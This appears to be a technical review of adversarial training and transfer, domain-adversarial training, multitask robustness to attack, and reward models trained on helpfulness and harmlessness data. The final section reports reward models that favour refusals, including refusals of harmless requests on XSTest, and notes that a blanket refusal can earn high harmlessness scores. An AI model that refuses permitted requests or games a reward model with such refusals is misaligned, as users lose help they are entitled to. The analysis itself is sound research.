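Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful non-robust features by building a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might take a picture of a dog, pick "cat" at random as the target, change the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and then label it "cat". A person still sees a dog, so only subtle patterns that the classifier associates with cats connect the picture to its new label.

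A new network trained on such pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original images scored 95.3%. In a stricter version, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible object would mislead it on the test. The network still scored 43.7%.

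Ilyas and colleagues also built a new training set from random images. They changed each image until it activated the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as an image from the original training set did, then gave it that image's label. A network trained on these new images in the ordinary way had considerable resistance to adversarial attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the network trained on them had almost none. So the training data, and not only the training method, can determine how robust a network becomes.

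Later work has qualified this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of a particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested non-robust features outside ordinary classification, for example in networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images, and found them much less useful there. This is a reason to expect adversarial training to help transfer by removing features that work only in a narrow setting, but it could also remove fine details that a new task needs.

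### Less accurate but better at transfer

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained networks of four sizes on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained an ordinary version of each network and adversarial versions with ℓ2 limits from 0.01 to 5. They then transferred the networks to 12 other datasets, both by training only a new final layer on frozen features, which amounts to a linear probe, and by full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

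The table gives the accuracy of the best ordinary and the best adversarially trained network, in per cent.

| Dataset | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, adversarial | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
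| Average of all 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

The average gain is about five points with frozen features and less than one point with full fine-tuning. Without the two CIFAR datasets, the gain with frozen features falls to 2.7 points. Salman and colleagues chose ε with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, so the gains don't come from picking the luckiest of many runs.

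The results for ResNet-50 show how much accuracy depends on ε. The first row gives accuracy on ImageNet itself, and the other rows give accuracy with frozen features.

| Dataset | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.8 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 91.1 | 94.8 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.2 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 75.4 |
| Caltech-256, shrunk first | 42.7 | 47.5 | 56.1 | 59.8 |
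| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 37.1 |
| Birdsnap, shrunk first | 13.9 | 15.4 | 21.7 | 23.0 |

The CIFAR-10 result fits very well with the claim that adversarial training produces features that transfer better. Adversarial training lowered the network's score by 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by 15 points on CIFAR-10. On Birdsnap, the same training lowered the score by 11 points.

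Salman and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how much fine detail a task requires. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to the network's input size leaves them blurred. When the researchers shrank the other datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, strong adversarial training helped there too. It therefore seems to produce a specific kind of robustness, in features that still work when fine detail is lost. When the images contain fine detail and the task needs it, as in telling bird species apart, a network that doesn't use that detail does worse.

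On several datasets, most of the reported gain comes from the widest network at a very small ε. With ResNet-50, adversarial training did not raise accuracy by even one point at any ε on Birdsnap, Caltech-256, Food or SUN397, a set of scenes. In the widest network, going from no adversary to an ε of 0.01 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.8% to 89.9%, while a network half as wide went from 81.3% to 81.0%. An ε of 0.01 allows an average change of less than a hundredth of one brightness level. It would be surprising if that alone added ten points in one network and none in the other. Perhaps the ordinary version of the widest network was an unusually poor baseline for frozen features. Salman and colleagues instead see a pattern in which width helps adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones.

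Adversarial training can improve transfer without a visible conflict with accuracy. At an ε of 0.01, the widest network was as accurate on ImageNet as its ordinary version (78.0% compared with 77.9%). At an ε of 3, ImageNet accuracy fell substantially, and transfer improved on some tasks and worsened on others. The loss of accuracy was itself harmful. Among six networks trained with an ε of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, with an R² of 0.97. The most likely explanation is that adversarial training helps by making features insensitive to certain small changes, and that its conflict with accuracy is a drawback.

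### The best perturbation size depends on the target

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They trained four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one normally and three adversarially, with perturbation limits of 3 in ℓ2, 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 8/255 in ℓ∞. They then fine-tuned these on six target datasets, varying the number of layers tuned and the sample size, to produce 14,400 networks in total.

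The ℓ2 network beat the ordinary one on all six datasets. Its advantage was largest when there were few target images, and on the datasets least like ImageNet (house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters). One would expect this if the ℓ2 network started with more useful features, since any network can learn the features it needs from a large target dataset.

Utrera and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the network rely less on texture and more on shape. They tested both networks on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph keeps its shapes but has the texture of a painting. The ordinary network scored 11.4% and the adversarially trained one 20.1%. After fine-tuning on such images, they scored 36.1% and 64.2%. Salman and colleagues found that networks trained directly on these painted images transferred less well than adversarially trained ones, so a preference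 for shape probably doesn't fully explain why adversarially trained networks transfer better.

Salman and colleagues found that CIFAR benefits from a larger ε than most of their other datasets, while Utrera and colleagues found that it benefits from a smaller ε than theirs. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams measured ε in different norms and compared CIFAR with different datasets. Salman and colleagues' datasets include sharp photographs of birds and aircraft, which require finer detail than CIFAR does. Utrera and colleagues' include digits and handwritten characters, which resemble ImageNet less than CIFAR does, so more of the ordinary ImageNet features are worth keeping for CIFAR. A developer who doesn't know the target task therefore can't know the best ε in advance.

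### Vision transformers and image-text models

These experiments used convolutional networks trained on one dataset, which was standard practice in 2020. Developers now often start from models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can classify images from a new dataset without further training, which is called zero-shot classification, by choosing the caption that best fits each image.

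*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making such models robust. TeCoA and FARE adversarially fine-tune the finished CLIP model on ImageNet, while ΔCLIP is a new model trained adversarially from the start on web images. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on unaltered images, including an average over nine datasets such as cars, flowers and satellite pictures. The TeCoA and FARE versions shown were trained against image changes of up to 4/255.

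| Model | Adversarial training | ImageNet | Nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| TeCoA | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 74.9 | 47.8 |
| FARE | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 70.8 | 56.6 |
| ΔCLIP | Pretraining on web images | 74.8 | 73.0 |

Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet seriously hurt performance on other datasets. Wang and colleagues think these models overfitted to ImageNet because it is much less varied than the web. ΔCLIP, which was adversarially pretrained, avoided most of this loss, though it scored only 37.8% on satellite pictures, compared with 62.6% for CLIP. But ΔCLIP is also a larger model with more training data and partly rewritten captions, and there is no model of the same size, trained on the same data without adversarial training, to compare it with. The results therefore show that an adversarially pretrained model can have good zero-shot transfer,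 but not that adversarial pretraining improves transfer. The varied data may explain most of ΔCLIP's advantage over the fine-tuned models.

Other results are similarly mixed. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that robust CLIP models lose some zero-shot accuracy on unaltered images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adversarially fine-tunes CLIP on web images instead of ImageNet, and finds that a penalty for changing the image representations too much helps preserve the model's zero-shot abilities.

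Adversarial training has some benefits for transfer. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models were better than existing measures at judging how similar two images look, with no training on that task. That fits the idea that these models rely more on features people can see. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports that a variant of adversarial training raised both ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy in vision transformers. The variant applies one shared pattern of changes, at several scales, to all images.

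Robustness may also transfer. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer, trained adversarially on many classification tasks, can resist attacks on new tasks learned from examples in its input. It needs more examples than an ordinary transformer, and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy remains.

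None of these studies repeats Salman and colleagues' comparison, which used matched networks, frozen features and many values of ε. The 2020 finding therefore stands for the networks they tested, but it may not hold for image-text models.

### Better losses, worse features

One version of TeCoA with a smaller ε raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 80.1% but cut its accuracy on cars from 77.9% to 50.2%. Training can evidently improve a model's performance on the training task while making its features worse for other tasks, and this can happen without an adversary.

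Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine objectives. The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The others changed the loss or added a constraint, such as a penalty on large outputs. Seven of the eight alternatives raised ImageNet accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but all eight reduced average accuracy with frozen features. Four of the objectives show the pattern, with averages over eight target datasets:

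| Objective | ImageNet | Frozen features | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 76.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 74.3 | 86.3 |
| Penalty on large outputs | 77.7 | 70.6 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 65.8 | 85.1 |

Cosine softmax scores each class by the direction of the activations and ignores their size. It and one other loss did best on ImageNet, but its features did much worse elsewhere.

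Kornblith and colleagues explain this by class separation, which measures how close together images of the same class are in the last hidden layer, relative to images in general. The objectives that beat the baseline moved classes further apart and images within a class closer together. That helps on ImageNet, where differences within a class don't matter. But a network that represents all sports cars almost identically has lost the details that distinguish one car model from another. When the features were frozen, accuracy on a dataset of car models was 60.3% for ordinary softmax and 36.7% for cosine softmax.

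CKA scores showed that the earlier layers were very similar whatever the objective, and that differences appeared only in about the last third of the network. This explains why full fine-tuning removed most of the gap between objectives. After fine-tuning, networks trained with either loss reached 91.3% when classifying car models.

In *Gradient Starvation*, a penalty on large outputs reduced reliance on shortcuts. In these experiments, the same kind of penalty made frozen features less useful for new tasks, so a constraint can improve one kind of robustness and harm another. Label smoothing, which works much like training on contradictory labels, helped on ImageNet but slightly hurt transfer. So even if conflicting labels do act as a regulariser, they may not produce more general features.

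### Hiding where the data came from

Domain-adversarial training uses a different kind of adversary, a second network trained to predict which domain an input came from. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from one hospital's scans and must then work at a second hospital, whose scans have no labels. The network might rely on some property of the first hospital's scanner. Ganin and colleagues (2016), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, tried to prevent this kind of problem by training the first network to produce features that don't let the second identify the domain, which in this example is the hospital.

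The method has three parts. A feature network f turns the scan x into a representation, a classifier c predicts the label y from it, and an adversary d predicts the domain s. The objective is

min over f and c, max over d, of L_label(c(f(x)), y) − λ L_domain(d(f(x)), s).

The adversary is trained to recognise the domain by lowering its loss, L_domain, while the feature network is trained to hide the domain by raising that loss. λ sets the weight given to hiding the domain relative to predicting the label. Ganin and colleagues trained both networks in a single backward pass by placing a step between the features and the adversary that leaves activations unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Unlabelled scans contribute only to L_domain.

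The two demands are compatible if some features predict the label equally well in both hospitals and reveal nothing about the hospital. But if pneumonia is more common in one hospital, a feature that reveals pneumonia also partly reveals the hospital.

For example, suppose half of the scans at the first hospital show pneumonia but only 10% at the second. If the features contain no information about which hospital a scan came from, they have the same distribution at both, so any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of scans at both. A classifier that is perfect at the first hospital flags half of the scans at the second, and at least 40% of its answers there are wrong. Flagging fewer scans moves some of the errors to the first hospital, but the two error rates still add up to at least 40%.

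Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version that also covers features that hide the domain imperfectly:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½ (D_label − D_feature)².

D_label is the distance between the label frequencies in the two domains, and D_feature is the distance between the distributions of the features. Both use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when D_label is at least as large as D_feature. In the hospital example with perfectly hidden domains, it guarantees only that the total error is at least about 7%, so it is much looser than the direct argument. But it does show that when label frequencies differ, making the features more alike raises the minimum error.

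Even when label frequencies are equal, the features may not transfer. The adversary tests only whether the features have the same overall distribution at both hospitals, so healthy scans from one could end up with the same features as pneumonia scans from the other. Without labels from the second hospital, the training objective doesn't prevent this. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which the feature distributions match perfectly, but any classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to 100%.

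### Domain-adversarial training in benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods with plain training in a common test called DomainBed. The test uses seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A network trains on all but one of a dataset's domains and is tested on the one left out. This is harder than the hospital case because the network sees no data from the new domain. Every method gets the same search over settings.

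When the researchers chose settings using data from the training domains, plain training averaged 66.6%, domain-adversarial training 66.1%, and a version of it that hides the domain separately within each class 65.6%. The best method, which matches simple statistics of the features across domains without an adversary, reached 67.5%. As with the methods for removing gradient conflict, much of the advantage reported earlier disappeared once plain training was tuned as carefully as the other methods.

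Unlabelled data from the new domain often doesn't improve transfer. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested domain-adversarial training and other methods that use such data on realistic changes of setting, such as new hospitals and new wildlife cameras. On most of the datasets, the methods did no better than training on labelled data alone.

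In *RLSbench*, Garg and colleagues (2023) examined the weakness that Zhao and colleagues had identified by testing 13 methods on more than 500 pairs of datasets, including text and tables, and varying how common each label was. Many methods failed when label frequencies differed between domains. The researchers then rebalanced the classes during training, using the network's predictions for unlabelled data, and afterwards adjusted the classifier to the estimated frequencies in the new domain. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the frequencies differed greatly, and changed it by less than half a point when they didn't differ. The methods therefore worked better once rebalancing had reduced the conflict between predicting the label and hiding the domain.

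## Are networks trained on several tasks harder to attack?

Adversarial training is slow and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proposed a faster alternative in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that networks are easy to attack partly because they are trained on too few tasks, and that adding tasks makes them more robust even without altered images in training.

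### Why more tasks might weaken an attack

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a small change δ to the input changes the loss by about g · δ. (The debate about conflict concerns gradients with respect to the weights.) The most damaging δ of ℓ2 length ε points along g and raises the loss by about ε‖g‖, so ‖g‖ is a rough measure of vulnerability.

Suppose a network has M tasks and the attacker wants to raise their average loss. The gradient that matters is then the average of the tasks' input gradients r₁, …, r_M, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Mao and colleagues' theorem makes the vulnerability proportional to

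√{ [1 + (2/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ﹤ᵢ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) / Cov(rᵢ, rᵢ)] / M }.

Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) is the average dot product of the gradients of tasks i and j, and Cov(rᵢ, rᵢ) is the average squared length of one gradient. Their ratio is a correlation, which is 1 if the two tasks always have the same gradient and 0 if their gradients are unrelated. The double sum counts each pair of tasks once. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the expression simplifies to √[(1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M], which gives these values:

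| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

With unrelated gradients, four tasks halve the vulnerability. With a correlation of 0.5, it never falls below 0.71, however many tasks the network has.

The proof assumes that all tasks have input gradients of the same typical size. If the first task's gradient has length 1 and the second task's gradient is perpendicular to it and has length 5, their average has length of about 2.5, so adding the second task makes the network more vulnerable by this measure.

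### What the average hides

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, and the first task's loss depends only on the first pixel and the second task's only on the second. The input gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average has length 0.71. With ε = 0.1, an attack on both tasks can raise the average loss by 0.071, compared with 0.1 for a network with one task. But an attack on only the first task can put the whole change into the first pixel and still raise that task's loss by 0.1, which the theorem does not rule out.

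The total damage doesn't fall either. The joint attack raises the sum of the two losses by 0.14, more than an attacker could raise the loss on one task. The vulnerability shrinks only because the theorem weights each task by 1/M.

The theorem's conclusion also depends on which norm limits the attack. Mao and colleagues choose the ℓ2 norm "without loss of generality", but an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 would let the attacker change both pixels by 0.1 and raise the average loss by 0.1, the same as with one task. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the tasks' gradients cancel only at pixels where they have opposite signs. All of Mao and colleagues' experiments used ℓ∞ attacks, so the theorem doesn't directly predict their results.

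### Attacks on all tasks and on one

The first experiments attacked every task at once. On Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, a network trained only on segmentation (labelling each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to) scored 15.8 out of 100 under attack. A network that also learned to estimate depth and reconstruct the image scored 16.4. Depth estimation under attack improved more, with the error falling from 6.81 to 5.81, but the error on ordinary images rose from 1.82 to 1.96.

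Mao and colleagues also added tasks one at a time on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. The joint input gradient became shorter with each added task except depth. This exception is another case of the unequal gradient problem, and they attribute it to the wide range of depth values.

These comparisons favour the multitask networks, because an attacker has to spread one small change over several tasks instead of concentrating on one. Attacking only the main task is a fairer test. On Cityscapes, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, the results were:

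| Attack on the main task | Segmentation alone | With reconstruction | Depth error alone | With segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 49.6 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| One step | 26.4 | 26.8 | 3.16 | 3.01 |
| 100 steps | 10.2 | 11.2 | 10.80 | 9.69 |
| 100 steps with momentum | 9.9 | 10.9 | 12.04 | 10.72 |

For segmentation, the second task hardly changed the effect of the attack. The 100-step attack lowered each network's score by 38.4 points, so the multitask network's advantage under attack was the same as its advantage on ordinary images. The depth result is better evidence of robustness, because the two networks were equally accurate without an attack and the multitask network had about 10% less error under attack.

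The largest experiment paired each of 11 Taskonomy tasks with each of the others, making 110 networks. Under attack, 90 of them did better on their main task than a network trained on that task alone. The average improvement across all 110 was about 10%. Segmentation gained from all ten partners, while reconstruction gained from only three. Pairing segmentation with depth raised its score from 13.4 to 19.3.

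The count of 90 is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the supplement to *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, the researchers trained each pair with two different weights on the second task and kept the more robust network. If all the networks were equally robust apart from chance, the better of two would beat a single baseline two thirds of the time, or in about 73 of 110 cases. The ten pairs for each main task also share one baseline, so one baseline that was weak by chance could produce ten apparent gains. Adding a second task probably does improve robustness on some tasks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

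Extra tasks also helped adversarially trained networks, raising segmentation scores by up to 2.4 points and cutting depth error by about 8%. But the multitask networks were trained on attacks against the main task alone and on attacks against all tasks together, so their training included more varied attacks as well as more objectives.

### When added tasks fail to help

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested the claim on 935 combinations of Taskonomy tasks. They confirmed it for ℓ2 attacks, but found no reliable benefit for ℓ∞ attacks that could change pixel values by more than 4 brightness levels. Larger networks did worse, and with ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multitask networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

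They argue that the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than their number. Their theorem sets an upper limit on how much the joint vulnerability can rise when a task is added, based on the size of the new task's input gradient and the largest input gradient among the existing tasks. The limit doesn't show that vulnerability will rise, but their measurements show that it often does. When they attacked a growing number of tasks in networks trained on five, most of the increase came when they added segmentation to the targets.

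Ghamizi and colleagues then tested whether better task weights would help. They used weights that earlier work had tuned for ordinary accuracy, and compared pairs of tasks under a basic attack and under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size. The table shows in how many of the 20 pairs the main task was less vulnerable than in a network trained on that task alone.

| Task weights | Basic attack | Stronger attack |
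|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11 | 9 |
| Tuned | 20 | 8 |

Tuned weights seemed to solve the problem under a basic attack, but not under a stronger one. With segmentation as the second task, the basic attack raised the depth error by 125% and the stronger one by 1,827%. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which the input gradient becomes a poor guide to the most damaging change. A simple attack then fails even though small changes to the input can still do damage. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on the length of the input gradient, since a short gradient may mean only that the attacker has to search harder.

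Ghamizi and colleagues write that single-task networks were never more vulnerable than multitask ones, but they were more vulnerable in 11 of the 20 equal-weight pairs. Predicting the orientation of surfaces became more robust with every partner task under both attacks. Edge detection became more robust with every partner under the basic attack, but less robust with every partner under the stronger one.

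The two teams also measured robustness differently. Mao and colleagues compared the errors under attack, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues compared how much an attack raised the error relative to its ordinary level. These measures can give opposite results. In one of Mao and colleagues' pairs, adding curvature estimation to 3D edge detection cut the error on ordinary images by 20% and the error under attack by 7%. But the relative increase went from 242% to 300%, so Ghamizi and colleagues' measure would rate the network as more vulnerable even though its error fell in both conditions. The difference in measures may account for some of the disagreement between the teams, but it can't explain why the tuned networks failed against the stronger attack.

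Ghamizi and colleagues recommend choosing second tasks that are themselves hard to attack, and testing combinations on a small network first. Vulnerability in ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.94 with vulnerability in ResNet-50. That figure seems to pool results across different main tasks, so it may mostly reflect that edge detection is easier to disrupt than segmentation in both networks. If so, it would be little help in choosing a second task for a given main task.

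### Shared layers can spread the damage

*Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) is the closest later test. The researchers varied how many layers the tasks shared, from separate networks to one fully shared network, and designed an attack that balances the damage across tasks. On NYUv2, the attack worsened performance by an average of 88% for separate networks and 109% for the fully shared one. They conclude that sharing makes networks more vulnerable.

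The rest of their data doesn't support such a simple rule. One NYUv2 design shared almost nothing, with 98% as many weights as the separate networks, and the attack worsened its performance by 121%. On Taskonomy, the attack worsened performance by 270% for the separate networks and 193% for the fully shared one. The fully shared networks had only a third as many weights as the separate ones on NYUv2 and a fifth as many on Taskonomy, so size could explain part of either result.

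Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that sharing helps an attack spread from one task to another. They measured this by dividing the average damage to the other tasks by the damage to the attacked task. For attacks on segmentation, this ratio was 0.02 with separate networks and 0.46 with full sharing. For attacks on surface orientation, it rose from 0.17 to 0.53.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) reports a similar pattern in separate networks for driving scenes. An attack built against an object detector with a ResNet-50 backbone (the layers that extract features) cut the score of a segmentation network with the same kind of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. An attack built against a detector with a transformer backbone cut the same network's score only to 10.1. The networks shared no weights, so this is indirect evidence about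 multitask networks, but it suggests that similar features give tasks similar weaknesses.

Multitask learning seems to promise both shared features and robustness to attack, but it is hard to get both. Mao and colleagues' argument for robustness depends on the tasks having weakly correlated input gradients, and tasks that rely on the same features are likely to have correlated ones. Their gradients may therefore cancel less when the tasks have more in common for shared layers to learn.

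Comparing the outputs of several tasks can still help a developer notice an attack. Chen and colleagues flagged an image as suspicious when an object detector and a segmentation network disagreed about which objects it contained. In their best results, this check scored 99.9% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. However, they built each attack against only one of the two networks, and an attacker who knew about the check could try to fool both in the same way.

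Training explicitly for the worst case has a larger and more consistent effect than adding tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' fully shared network, adversarial training cut the damage from one version of their balanced attack from 89% to 17%, though it worsened ordinary performance by about 14 to 17%. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) reports that networks trained with a worst-case requirement resisted attack better than networks trained with existing MGDA methods on images of several digits. Both kinds of network were trained on several tasks, so the number of tasks doesn't explain the difference. *GAT*, a later paper by Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, uses extra tasks to supplement adversarial training.

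### Better features or cancelling gradients?

One of Mao and colleagues' experiments shows that gradients can cancel without any change in the features. They took a trained segmentation network, treated each output pixel as a separate task, and attacked random sets of pixels. The more pixels they attacked at once, the smaller the joint gradient became and the more accurate the network was under attack. Its weights stayed the same, so better features cannot explain the higher accuracy.

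Conflict between tasks can create the same false impression of robustness. If two tasks have exactly opposite input gradients, ρ is −1 and the formula gives a vulnerability of zero, because any small change to the input that raises one loss lowers the other by the same amount. The network looks perfectly robust to an attack on the average loss, but an attacker can disrupt either task as easily as before.

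Gradients cancelling during an attack can't explain gains when the attacker targets only one task, such as the 10% lower depth error on Cityscapes. Those gains could come from better features, ordinary regularisation or gradient masking. A more direct test would freeze the shared layers, fit a linear probe for a task that none of the networks had trained on, and attack the probe's predictions with the strongest methods. For now, cancelling gradients are enough to explain gains against attacks on all tasks at once, and there is only weak evidence that extra tasks produce features that are harder to attack.

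## What happens inside a reward model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together?

Most of the experiments so far used tasks that a single network could fully satisfy. Chatbot developers' goals often conflict, since they want a reward model to give high scores to answers that are both helpful and harmless. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on each goal alone and on both together, then compared their scores and their neurons.

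### What contradictory comparisons do to the scores

A reward model's preference loss for one pair of answers is

−log σ(d),

where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) gives the model's predicted probability of that preference. If d is 2, the model predicts the preference with 88% confidence and the loss is 0.13. If the person prefers the other answer instead, d is −2 and the loss is 2.13.

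If half of the comparisons favour answer A over answer B and the other half favour B, the average loss is lowest when both answers get the same score. If 75% favour A, the loss is lowest when A scores log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, higher than B. Contradictory comparisons therefore pull the scores together, much as training one output on two contradictory targets amounts to training it on their average.

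### Two halves with different standards

Tanwar and Atanasova used HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic researchers introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For the helpfulness half, paid workers asked a language model for help with questions, writing or plans, and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two, which counts as the worse answer in training.

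These standards can require opposite choices. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), people ranked each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the question was how to become a serial killer, the more complete and better organised answer ranked higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. In HH-RLHF, each pair has only one label, so the preferred answer would depend on which half of the dataset the pair was in.

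But the two halves mostly contain different kinds of request, so they conflict less than this example suggests. A network that could recognise harmful requests could favour refusals for those and full answers for the rest. Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may work this way, first classifying the request and then choosing a score. The halves are more compatible the more clearly a request shows which standard applies, so a trade-off is most likely to remain for borderline requests.

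Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other. They saw no such tension when they added comparisons of summaries to the combined data. Large models trained on this mixture were as accurate on each part as models trained on that part alone, but no more accurate.

### Fifty-four reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova started from six language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained each one separately on the helpfulness half of the training data, the harmlessness half, and both halves together, with three random seeds, which produced 54 reward models. The largest had 1.7 billion weights. They then tested the models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks.

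Here are the average accuracies on six of these tasks, in per cent. Each task offers two answers, so guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |
| LLMBar Manual | 20.7 | 65.5 | 20.9 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
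| XSTest, should answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

AlpacaEval tests ordinary instruction following. The two LLMBar tasks are adversarial, with wrong answers that look helpful. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as "How can I smash my exam next week?"

To measure how much the mixed models kept of what the single-goal models could do, Tanwar and Atanasova define

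retention = |C_both ∩ (C_help ∪ C_harm)| / |C_help ∪ C_harm|,

where each C is the set of test items that a model gets right. The denominator counts the items that at least one single-goal model gets right, and the numerator counts how many of those the mixed model also gets right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was as high as 0.96 on AlpacaEval Hard and as low as 0.24 on LLMBar Neighbor.

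They conclude that joint training loses much of what separate training teaches. However, their retention measure is hard to interpret. If all three models guessed independently on a two-answer test, retention would be 0.5. The two kinds of single-goal model also tend to make opposite choices, so at least one is right on nearly every item, and retention is little more than the mixed model's accuracy. On harmlessness tasks, the mixed models' average accuracy was 61%, almost the same as their retention.

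The averages also favour models that always refuse, because five of the eight harmlessness tasks reward refusals and only two reward answering. Only joint training taught the models to tell when a refusal was appropriate. On XSTest, the models trained on harmlessness almost always favoured refusal, and those trained on helpfulness an answer. If the two XSTest tasks count equally, both groups average just over 50%, while the mixed models average 75%.

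### A reversed preference for elaborate answers

The models trained only on harmlessness did best on the adversarial helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova take this to mean that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive answers. But these models scored only about 18% on AlpacaEval Easy, where they had to choose between answers from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Random guessing would have scored about 50%.

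A single reversed preference could explain both results: harmlessness training may teach a model to give lower scores to elaborate, eager answers. Such a model would do very badly on AlpacaEval Easy, where the elaborate answer is usually better, and well on LLMBar, where the more impressive answer is often wrong. Reversing all the choices of the harmlessness-only models would give them 82% on AlpacaEval Easy and 26% on LLMBar Neighbor, close to the helpfulness-only models' 87% and 23%. This explanation is an inference from the published accuracies, and Tanwar and Atanasova did not test it.

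The way Bai and colleagues collected their data makes this more plausible. They note that replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score. Because workers picked the more harmful answer, the data also contains little information about sophisticated answers to harmful requests. In one of their tests, a detailed but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections scored much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance. A model that gave lower scores to elaborate answers would have ranked the two correctly without any information about elections.

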